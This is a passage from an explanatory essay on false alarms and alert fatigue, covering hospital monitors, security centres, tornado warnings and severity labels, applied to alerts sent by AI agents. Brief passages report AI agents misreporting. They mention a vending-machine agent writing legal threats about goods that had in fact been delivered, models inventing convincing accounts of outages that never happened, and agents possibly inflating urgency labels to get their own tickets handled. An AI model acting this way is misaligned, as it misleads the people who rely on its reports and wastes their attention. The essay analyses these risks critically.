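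Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and participants without the aid monitored the system better. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations, even when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. An engineer who trusts a false SEV-1 page over a normal-looking graph would be making the same mistake.

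People may trust machines more in an emergency. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room and then staged a fire emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The study was small and used a physical robot, and participants may have followed it because that seemed safer than doing nothing.

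There is also evidence that people give machines less weight. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it do better than a human. The participants had time to think and no alarm was sounding, which may partly explain why they behaved so differently from the people who followed the robot.

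Text that seems to come from a machine can also make people distrustful. Jakesch and colleagues, in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. When the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, participants trusted hosts less if they thought AI had written their profiles. They didn't show this distrust when they believed AI had written all the profiles. Workplace messages are usually a mixture too, so people might discount the ones they recognise as an agent's.

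Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't determine how people will treat it. The employee at Meta followed an agent's advice despite such a label, while Rob Pike was furious about an email identified as coming from an AI. The recipient of a page may not think about who wrote it. An agent's page makes the same sound and shows the same severity levels as any other, so people may trust it as much as they trust the paging system. Even an engineer who distrusts the agent has to wake up and open a laptop to find out whether it is right.

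## What happens to people's responses when most alarms are false?

An accurate alarm system can still give mostly false alarms because emergencies are rare. Suppose an agent reviews 100,000 events, and 1 in every 1,000 is a real emergency. It detects 99% of the emergencies and raises an alarm for 2% of the harmless events. The 100 emergencies produce 99 true alarms, and the 99,900 harmless events produce 1,998 false ones. Of the 2,097 alarms, about 4.7% are real.

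Statisticians call that share the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate *b* (the share of events that are emergencies), the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f*:

positive predictive value = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The table shows the result for different base rates and false-alarm rates, with detection fixed at 99%.

| Real emergencies | 5% false-alarm rate | 2% false-alarm rate | 0.2% false-alarm rate |
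|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 events | 16.7% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 events | 1.9% | 4.7% | 33.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 events | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.7% |

Better detection hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. In the first example, an agent that caught every emergency would raise that share only from 4.7% to 4.8%. Making the service more reliable lowers it. If engineers prevent nine out of ten emergencies and leave the agent as it is, only one alarm in 200 will be real. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automated alerts, notes that rare hazards lead to even more false alarms when designers also want few misses.

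The phrase "false-alarm rate" can mislead because it has two meanings. Here it means the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, which is 2% in this example. Hospital researchers and weather forecasters often use it to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 95% in the same example. A company could truthfully advertise a 2% false-alarm rate for an agent whose alarms are false 20 times out of 21.

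Such an agent would still pass the break-even test for the overnight page, because 4.7% is above 2.5%. But that test assumes the engineer responds to the twentieth false page the same way as to the first.

### Monitors in intensive care

Intensive care patients are attached to monitors that track their heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing, and sound an alarm when something looks wrong. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients in five units of a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

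Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six heart-rhythm types, mainly by checking the heart's electrical signal as recorded from several angles, and found that 88.8% were false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of all the alarms judged, so the overall figure could have been quite different in another month. Still, other research has found similar rates. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that up to 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

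Even a true alarm often needed no response. The monitors gave 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and 502 of them were true. One patient accounted for 334 of those, and an implanted device ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds or more, the minimum length for considering drug treatment under guidelines. Without that one patient's true alarms, a nurse who went to the bedside for every alarm would have found an episode that long about once in 300 visits. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died, three of them under do-not-resuscitate orders.

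Many of the alarms had mundane causes. Brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a lethal heart rhythm. One patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130. Nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

### A better model with mostly false alerts

Newer hospital software combines many pieces of information into a prediction, so it is more like an AI agent than a monitor with fixed limits is. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model. It uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and updates its score every 15 minutes.

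In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which about 12% involved sepsis, and missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Most of the flagged patients with sepsis received antibiotics in good time, but 183 didn't, or about one for every 38 flagged stays.

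Whether an alarm counts as false depends partly on who defines the emergency. Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with the alert threshold in each system set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better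 in all four systems, with sepsis in 13–26% of the visits it flagged, compared with 7–14% for the old one.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Visits without sepsis that the model flagged | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

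As in the invented example, the chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate. The model wrongly flagged 4% of sepsis-free visits at MetroHealth and 12% in Oregon, but a flag at MetroHealth was less likely to be right because a smaller share of patients there had sepsis.

These percentages count each visit once, but staff may get several alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold and found that a hospital would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 test of the second version, found that about 14.5% of flagged hospital stays involved sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

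An agent that watches a computer system has this problem too, because each check is another chance to be wrong. If it checks a service every minute and raises a false alarm on 2% of checks, it will produce about 29 false alarms a day for that service alone.

### Alarms that are right but don't matter

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 people across seven of them. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. In the survey, one person said that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 people surveyed agreed that their tools often gave false positives, and two disagreed.

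In the interviews, analysts called many of these alarms "benign triggers", meaning that the software had correctly found what it was looking for, but there was an innocent explanation. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a kind of folding table. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm about an attack on the database. The analyst who described this said the team couldn't turn the alarm off.

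A more accurate detector wouldn't remove benign triggers, because it would still lack information about the business, not the network. An agent that pages someone about a disk filling up at a safe pace makes a similar error. It might do better than older software, but only if somebody gave it access to the company's sales catalogue or maintenance calendar and kept those records current. One security team spent time investigating a flood of unfamiliar traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, although the networking team sat next to them.

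More recent research has replaced some of the estimates with counts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. No team could read that many, so software has to filter them first.

People seem fairly good at judging alarms, but not at explaining their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre alarms from their own workplace. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% is hard to interpret by itself, because if only 1 alarm in 100 signalled an attack, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

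### How people adapt

Alert fatigue means that people respond to alerts more slowly, less thoroughly or not at all after seeing many that didn't matter. In the best-known experiment on this, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true (*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 1995). About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all of them or none.

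The alarms also came in three levels of urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and matching cockpit sounds. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reports that urgency only modestly changed how often and how fast people responded. A red light therefore does little to restore trust in an alarm that is usually false.

Matching can waste nearly all of a detector's accuracy. In the opening example, the agent raised 99 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. If people answered 4.7% of the alarms and couldn't tell which were real, they would respond to about five of the 100 emergencies. Now suppose a stricter agent catches only 80 emergencies but raises 100 false alarms. Its alarms are real 44% of the time, so people who match would answer about 36 of the 80. On these assumptions, people would respond to about seven times as many emergencies with the stricter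 agent, even though it misses more of them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites earlier work that similarly concluded that people and automation together may outperform people alone only if false alarms are fairly rare.

This calculation probably exaggerates the damage. Bliss and colleagues didn't test alarms that were true less than 25% of the time, and the students had less at stake than a nurse or an engineer on call. People at work can also look for clues before deciding whether to respond. The security analysts had the most respect for alarms based on rules they had written themselves, and the least for tools that didn't explain their alarms. One analyst said such tools can't earn "really high respect".

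Drew and colleagues describe hospital clinicians who adapt to frequent false alarms by silencing alarms from a central desk without checking on the patient, or by disabling them permanently. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious US hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

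Security teams have made similar choices. In 2013, a newly installed detection system at the retailer Target found attackers' malicious software and raised an alarm before they stole customers' card details. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. Staff had also turned off a function that could have deleted the software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that many security centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made staff distrust their tools.

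The evidence that fatigue causes missed alarms is weaker than the term "alarm fatigue" suggests. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers haven't established how strongly the number of alarms is linked to fatigue, or agreed on how to measure it. Drew and colleagues counted alarms and judged their accuracy, but didn't measure how nurses responded. A nurse who doesn't come may also be busy with another patient. According to the 2020 review, responding to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time, so even a nurse who takes every alarm seriously may not reach them all quickly.

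### Do tornado warnings cry wolf?

Tornado warnings show how people respond to false alarms outside the laboratory, when lives are at risk. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. If people responded as Bliss's students did, most would ignore the warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck different parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The analysis controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength and how early the warning came. But it didn't measure what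 people did when they heard a warning, so it can't confirm that they ignored it.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report 804 phone interviews with households in counties affected by 17 weather events, each conducted within about a month of the event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or done anything else to protect themselves. The odds of taking action fell by about 18% for every 10-percentage-point rise in the share of warnings that were false.

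These people didn't seem to know how often the warnings were false. Almost two-thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although more than half of the warnings were false in most of the counties. The official figures predicted how people responded, but their own ratings didn't. False alarms may affect people even if they don't keep count, or the counties may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to recruit took part.

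A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern US and found no such effect. Neither the number of warnings nor the actual share of false alarms in a person's county predicted whether that person reported taking protective action. On average, participants guessed that 39% of warnings were false. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

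That result is less decisive than the size of the survey suggests. In the participants' counties, an average of about 87% of warnings had been false over the previous five years, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. Because so many counties had high false alarm rates, the survey couldn't show much about what happens when false alarms are rare. It also relied on participants' reports of their own past behaviour. When Lim and colleagues asked participants how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to follow future warnings, but 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings.

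Researchers also disagree about what one experiment on winter weather warnings showed. PreventionWeb describes it as the first evidence that false alarms lead people to disregard weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against that effect, because lowering the share of false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance. Both could be right if false alarms reduce compliance somewhat but a modest drop in their share doesn't restore it.

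False alarms probably do make some people less likely to take shelter, since Simmons and Sutter measured the outcome that matters most and Trainor's interviews fit their explanation. But the effect seems much weaker than in the laboratory, likely in part because tornado warnings are rare. The counties in the southeastern survey averaged about 12 or 13 warnings in five years, while an intensive care monitor in San Francisco made that many sounds in about 20 minutes.

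Residents also get little feedback, because no official message tells them that a warning was false, and a tornado that misses their street may have hit another. Many are also forgiving. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen, while 35% described a warning without good cause. In Lim's surveys, people reported relief and gratitude after false alarms, and barely more anger than during the warning. By contrast, an engineer who gets a false page at 3 a.m. finds out within minutes that it was false, and may be less grateful.

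### When an AI agent raises the alarm

The arithmetic applies to any sender, so an AI agent that watches for rare emergencies will give mostly false alarms unless it is very rarely wrong about harmless events. People's responses are harder to predict because none of these studies tested alerts written by AI agents, so we can only infer from older systems. If an agent sends several alerts a day and recipients soon learn which were false, they will probably start to ignore it, as clinicians ignore monitors. If it sends two or three a year, they may go on trusting it, as many people trust tornado warnings.

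Unlike a heart monitor, an agent can explain its alarms. It could state which measurement changed, how long the change lasted and what else might have caused it. That would address the analysts' main complaint about unexplained alarms, and it could let a recipient dismiss a false one without opening a laptop. A good explanation might also make a false alarm seem reasonable in hindsight, like a warning about a storm that changed course. But an explanation only helps if it's accurate, and an agent can write a convincing account of an outage that didn't happen, just as one of the vending machine agents wrote detailed legal threats about goods that its supplier had delivered.

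Older false alarms are also easy to recognise because they repeat. A nurse learns what toothbrushing looks like on the screen, and an analyst learns that the drop table alarm means another sale. These shortcuts are risky, since the next alarm might be real, but they save a lot of time. But a language model can describe the same harmless dip in traffic as a failing database on Monday and a cyberattack on Tuesday, with plausible evidence for each. Knowing that the first message was a false alarm doesn't let the recipient dismiss the second, and they may not even realise that both had the same cause.

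It may also be harder to learn how far to trust an agent. Bliss's students heard alarms of a fixed reliability and adjusted to it. An agent might be reliable about full disks and poor at spotting attacks, but send both kinds of alert from the same account in the same confident tone. Its reliability could also change overnight if the company switched models or reworded its instructions. People could distrust its good alerts because of its bad ones, or keep trusting it after it has become less accurate.

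Suppose someone needs five seconds to dismiss a familiar false alarm but five minutes to check a new and plausible one. If there are 20 false alarms for every real one, dismissing familiar ones takes less than two minutes per real emergency, while checking plausible ones takes an hour and 40 minutes.

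## Why do priority labels drift towards urgent?

Priority labels should save people from having to check every alert fully. If the labels are right, an engineer can deal with the SEV-1 incidents today and leave the cosmetic bugs for next week. But the sender usually chooses the label, and a label that is too high mostly hurts the recipient. Senders therefore have a reason to aim high, and if enough of them do, recipients can no longer use the labels to tell cases apart. This priority inflation can happen without any sender lying.

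### The sender's threshold

An agent that notices a possible problem can make two mistakes. It can send an urgent message about nothing, or it can keep quiet about something that matters. Let *F* be the cost charged to the sender for a false alarm and *M* the cost charged for a missed problem. For an agent, these charges could be scores in training, instructions from its owner, or complaints that lead the owner to change its settings. If the problem is real with probability *p*, sending costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and silence costs *p* × *M*. Sending is therefore cheaper when

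*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Sheng and Ling give this formula in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* and credit it to a 2001 paper by Elkan. The formula differs slightly from the earlier calculation about the 3 a.m. page, which counted the disruption of waking the engineer even if the outage was real.

Suppose an agent loses 100 points for missing a problem and 1 point for a false alarm. Its threshold for paging someone is then a 1/101, or about 1%, probability of a problem, so it will send a page even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong. Now suppose each false page also does 20 points of harm to the person who gets it. If the agent lost those points too, its threshold would rise to 21/121, or about 17%. When the probability is between 1% and 17%, paging makes sense for the agent but does more harm than good overall, so the agent will send too many pages even if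 its estimates are perfectly accurate.

The estimates are rarely perfect, and errors in them can make the formula set the wrong threshold. Sheng and Ling compared the formula with a slower method, which searches past cases for the threshold whose mistakes would have done the least harm. The slower method did better on nine of 12 datasets and equally well on one. A company that records which pages were justified could use the slower method to set its own threshold.

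### Twenty tickets for one person

Suppose that ten agents each file two tickets a day with the same person, who can handle five a day. Two of the 20 tickets are truly urgent. If the agents label them honestly, the person handles both urgent tickets and has time for three others. If the agents mark all 20 as urgent and the person picks at random, each ticket has a 25% chance of being handled. The person gets to both of the truly urgent tickets on about 5% of days, and to neither on about 55%.

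The table shows what happens as more agents exaggerate.

| Tickets marked urgent | Chance of handling a ticket marked urgent | Chance of handling any other ticket |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 100% | 17% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |
| 20 | 25% | – |

The first agent to exaggerate raises its ordinary ticket's chance of being handled from 17% to 100%. The truly urgent tickets still get handled at first, because the person can keep up with everything marked urgent until there are six such tickets. By then, nobody will look at an ordinary ticket that is labeled honestly, so the remaining agents have even more reason to exaggerate. The person still handles only five tickets a day, so the agents as a group gain nothing, and the only lasting change is that the truly urgent tickets now usually wait.

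A real person would read the titles and learn which senders to trust rather than pick at random, but reading takes some of the time that the labels should have saved. If sorting 20 tickets takes as long as handling one, the person can handle only four tickets instead of five.

### When a label tells the recipient nothing

Marking a ticket as urgent usually takes the sender no extra effort and carries no penalty, so it is what economists call cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when people can believe such statements. In its first example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and an applicant called Sally knows which she is suited to. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, so the company can believe her. In the second example, Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She would claim high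 ability even if she lacked it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

A sender that always gains from a faster response is like Sally in the second example. Many senders are probably somewhere in between. They want a somewhat faster response than the facts justify, but they don't want to wake people over a spelling mistake. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this middle case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They found that the sender sorts cases into broad groups instead of describing each one exactly, and can give the recipient more information when their interests are closer.

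A small version of their model produces priority inflation. Suppose the true urgency of tickets is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and there are two labels, "ordinary" and "urgent". The recipient responds to every ticket with a given label in the same way, based on the average urgency of those tickets. Each sender wants a response one point stronger than its ticket's urgency warrants, and considers a weaker response than that as bad as one that is too strong by the same amount.

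If senders were unbiased, the line between "ordinary" and "urgent" would be at 5. With a one-point bias, it settles at 3. A ticket at exactly 3 would get a response of 1.5 if labelled "ordinary" and 6.5 if labelled "urgent". Its sender wants 4, which is halfway between the two, so has no preference between the labels. Senders of anything above 3 prefer "urgent", so 70% of tickets get that label. A two-point bias moves the line to 1, and 90% of tickets are labelled "urgent". At 2.5 points, every ticket is, so the label gives no information about priority.

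Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem. With a one-point bias, only two labels can keep separate meanings. PagerDuty's severity scheme has five levels, which could all keep separate meanings only if the bias were less than a quarter of a point.

The recipient in this model knows about the bias and is never fooled, so the harm comes from lost information. But someone new to an agent's messages doesn't know how much to discount them. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should. An agent's first exaggerated labels may therefore work quite well, because people read them as they would read a colleague's. The model also describes where labels settle but not how quickly.

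### Attention as a shared resource

With many senders, each message also competes with the others for recipients' attention. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, attributes overload to the choices senders make once messages become cheap to send. Making messages more expensive shifts the work of sorting them from recipients to senders, who already know what the messages contain.

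*Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) compares the problem to overfishing. Each sender uses up some of the recipient's attention and ignores the effect on everyone else's messages. In the model, recipients can't judge a message before opening it, so the chance that they read any one message is the number they open divided by the number they receive (5/20 in the ticket example). A sender keeps sending as long as that chance, multiplied by the value of being read, exceeds the cost of sending. An agent's message costs so little to send that even a tiny chance of being read is enough.

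In their work on advertising, Anderson and de Palma report that nearly half of US bulk mail was thrown away unopened. They conclude that a small tax on messages helps when recipients are overloaded, because the senders with the least to gain drop out. If those senders' messages were also the least useful to recipients, the average message improves and recipients open more of them. The same reasoning supports deposits and interruption budgets for agents.

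But if recipients have attention to spare, a small subsidy works best in the model, because senders also ignore the good their messages do. A team that hears from one agent twice a month could make things worse by discouraging its messages. Companies have an advantage over the postal service because they often both run the agents and employ the recipients, so they can consider the burdens on both sides when they set the rules.

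### How reliable are the labels that people choose?

Evidence from software projects shows that people disagree about labels, which is slightly different from the theory's prediction that labels will be too high. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the unreliability of bug severity data*, looked at duplicate bug reports, which describe the same fault. If severity labels were reliable, duplicates would have the same one. Among the duplicates they studied, 29% in OpenOffice, 37% in Mozilla and 51% in Eclipse belonged to groups with conflicting labels.

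The researchers checked 437 of the conflicting groups by hand and confirmed that about 95% described the same problem. In some cases, one person had reported the same bug twice with different labels. These labels matter because 16 of the 21 developers who answered a survey said they considered severity always or most of the time when fixing a bug. Tian and colleagues cite research in which more than 90% of reports kept their original severity until the bug was resolved.

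However, the method measures only disagreement, so it would miss inflation if every reporter exaggerated by the same amount, because duplicates would still match. The study also hints that people don't always exaggerate. It left out reports labelled "normal", because some reporters leave that default in place without thinking, and this removed more than three-quarters of the duplicates in each project. Many of those reporters could easily have chosen a higher label but didn't bother. If a tool's default were "high", an equally careless agent could overstate urgency by leaving it in place.

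Experts also disagree about how severe security flaws are. *An Investigation into Inconsistency of Software Vulnerability Severity across Data Sources* (Croft, Babar and Li, 2021) describes rating severity as a difficult and subjective manual task, although organisations often use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

Neither of these studies follows labels over the years, so drift in software labels is still a prediction from incentives. To test it, researchers would need to know what share of reports had the top label each year and have independent experts rate a sample from each year on a fixed scale. Without those ratings, a rise in urgent labels could mean that more things were going wrong. Ambulance dispatch and the "high importance" flag in email would also be good places to test for drift, because there too someone chooses a priority and other people bear the burden.

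### Severity ratings by language models

Two studies from October 2026 tested how well language models choose the label. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) gave eight models reports from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. No model recognised more than one of the 25 reports whose true rating was Low. Seven of the eight models rated too many reports High, as many as 123 when the correct number was 77.

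The paper suggests this happens because high ratings are easier to justify. A report needs only one plausible way to exploit the flaw to support a high rating, but a low rating implies that nothing worse is possible, which a report rarely shows. Similarly, an agent watching a server can find one sign of trouble in the logs, but the logs may contain nothing that rules trouble out.

The models didn't rate everything Critical, though. They gave that label to between 2 and 46 reports, when the true number was 43. The model that rated only two reports Critical would be more likely to let an emergency wait than to raise a false one. The errors therefore look more like ratings crowding into the upper middle of the scale than a general rise. The models include GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, which are several generations old, so newer models may do better.

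*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) trained small models on bug reports from Eclipse and tested them on 2,000 others. Llama 3 correctly labelled 36% of the Critical reports. Qwen 2.5 correctly labelled 69% of them, but only 21% of the Minor ones. If a company switched from one of these models to the other, its number of critical tickets could change suddenly even though its software had not.

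People chose the labels that study treats as correct, and Eclipse is the project where Tian and colleagues found the most disagreement. A second person may have agreed with the models on some of their apparent errors. Tian and colleagues make a similar point about older classifiers, which they judged to perform well when they measured agreement in a way that allowed for human inconsistency.

In both tests, the models rated reports that somebody else had written, and they had nothing to gain from a higher label. An agent that needs its own ticket resolved is in a position more like Sally's in the second example, and neither study measured how having that stake affects an agent's ratings.

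### What could push agents towards urgent labels?

Penalties for missed problems are one likely cause. If an owner criticizes an agent harshly for missing an outage but only mildly for filing a needless ticket, the formula gives a low threshold. It is unclear how often developers or owners treat agents this way, but some models do behave as if they would be penalized for staying silent.

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 233 recordings of people coding, writing and going about daily life. At each step, a model could offer help or stay silent. GPT-4o offered help at 98% of the moments when it would have been welcome, but only 48% of its offers were welcome. GPT-4o-mini offered help at all of those moments, and 35% of its offers were welcome. Judging by these scores, it offered help at about 99% of opportunities. Both models date from 2024. Three language models judged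 by majority vote whether each offer was welcome, and their verdicts matched the consensus of human volunteers on 89% of a sample.

Fu and colleagues then trained a small model with a version of the threshold formula that weighs unwanted offers against missed chances to help. Training raised the share of right moments it caught from 74% to 99%, and the share of its offers that were welcome from 73% to 77%. A model can therefore catch nearly every right moment without interrupting all the time. But the formula wasn't enough by itself: in one comparison, a threshold based only on weighing those two errors caught 39% of the right moments, while a plain 50% threshold caught 92%. The researchers blame poor estimates of when people needed help. An offer of help is also much milder than a page, so these results show a tendency to speak up, not to exaggerate urgency.

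Agents may also raise the priority of an ordinary ticket when nobody replies to it. The recipient may have missed the ticket or decided that it can wait, and an agent told to get it resolved can't easily tell which. The vending machine agent that shortened its deadlines each day did something similar, but that is a single old case in a simulation.

The ticket example shows how quickly persistence could spoil honest labels. On the first day, the agents mark only the two urgent tickets as urgent, and the person handles five and leaves 15. Suppose the agents refile those 15 as urgent the next morning because nobody has dealt with them. With that day's two real emergencies, 17 tickets now have the top label and each has a 29% chance of being handled, so the labels are nearly useless by the second day. The rule is invented, but a sensible person might write one like it for a single agent without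 thinking about the other nine.

An agent usually can't see its recipient's other work, either. In the threshold example, a false page did harm worth 20. If the engineer is already working on a real outage, the harm might be 200, and the agent should then wait to page until the probability reaches about 67%. An agent that watches only one service can't make this adjustment. It may also treat the worst problem it has seen as severe, even if the service only displays a lunch menu. There is no direct evidence that this limited view leads agents to choose more urgent labels, but it would be fairly easy to test by giving some agents access to the recipient's queue and comparing their labels with those of agents without access.

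### A check every half hour

Some agents look for things to report even if nothing has happened. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a person's files, email and chat apps, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* ran on it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, the standard setup includes a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, unless the company that supplies the model sets another interval. If the agent finds something, OpenClaw sends the agent's owner a direct message. Otherwise, the agent gives a set reply that OpenClaw doesn't pass on.

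An agent that checks every half hour makes 48 checks a day. If it wrongly decides that something needs attention in 2% of them, it will send about one false notice a day on average, with a 62% chance of at least one on any given day. If something really needs attention once a week, only about 13% of the notices will be justified. The 2% is an assumption, not a measurement of OpenClaw.

The number of false notices depends heavily on the settings. An older version of OpenClaw's documentation describes an optional setting for active hours. Limiting the checks to between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. would cut them to 26 a day and the false notices to about one every two days. Without that setting, the checks ran all night. That version didn't send results to outside chat apps unless the owner asked for it, and its standard prompt included an instruction not to repeat old tasks. The newer version sends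 results to the owner by default and no longer filters out duplicate messages, so an agent that keeps making the same mistake could report it every half hour.

But the agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used these checks, which surprised Shapira and colleagues. The cause may be partly technical, since another kind of scheduled task often failed to run until an upgrade midway through the study. The set-up could also explain the contrast with GPT-4o-mini's constant offers. Fu and colleagues prompted their models to be proactive, while OpenClaw's agents follow a checklist, and someone has to write one that gives them a reason to send a message. The first item on the sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation is "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?"

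## What have automated reports done to the people who must sort them?

Software maintainers were sorting messages from machines long before AI agents existed. Much of this work happens in open-source projects, which publish their code so that anyone can use it and suggest changes. Developers call a suggested change a pull request, and maintainers decide whether to merge it. Most of these exchanges are public, so researchers can measure how much arrived, how much maintainers accepted and how long they took to answer.

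### Bots before language models

The older bots follow fixed rules to test new code, greet newcomers, propose updates or close inactive discussions. Wessel, Wiese and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used or built such bots for *Don't Disturb Me* (2021), and 12 described noise as a problem.

People often complained about the timing of bot messages. One interviewee got a notification three minutes after making a change, went back to see what somebody wanted, and found a message from a bot. Another had dealt with 30 bots on one project, each commenting independently. A bot that closes inactive discussions can also break down for a while and then post every comment it missed at once. Some people overlooked important comments from colleagues among the automatic ones. They coped by changing a bot's settings or by no longer following a project's notifications, which also blocks notifications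 from the people in it.

The most visible of these bots is Dependabot, which opens a pull request when a library that a project relies on has a new version. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,823 projects that had received about 300 of these requests each. Developers merged 70% of the 502,752 routine ones, typically within about four hours. They merged only about a third of the requests from an older bot, Greenkeeper, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), although projects with such notifications still updated 1.6 times as often as projects without them. Dependabot's merge rate is somewhat inflated in this comparison because the 2022 study left out projects that had merged fewer than ten of its requests.

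Even in these projects, developers often cut back on Dependabot's pull requests later. The bot keeps at most five open at a time unless someone changes the limit, and 36% of the configurations allowed more. But when developers changed the limit more than 90 days after adopting the bot, they lowered it 62.5% of the time. About 11% of the projects dropped Dependabot. Only 27 of those 206 projects gave a reason, and nine of the 27 blamed the notifications, which one developer called "annoying and pointless". More than two-thirds of the 206 kept automating their updates, either with another bot or on their own.

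In a survey of 131 developers, 73% said they gave higher priority to Dependabot's automated requests to merge security updates, yet developers took longer on average to merge these than routine updates. He et al. suggest that developers consider some of the security flaws irrelevant. One developer wanted Dependabot to ignore flaws in tools that developers use only while writing the software, because those tools never reach its users.

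### False reports at curl

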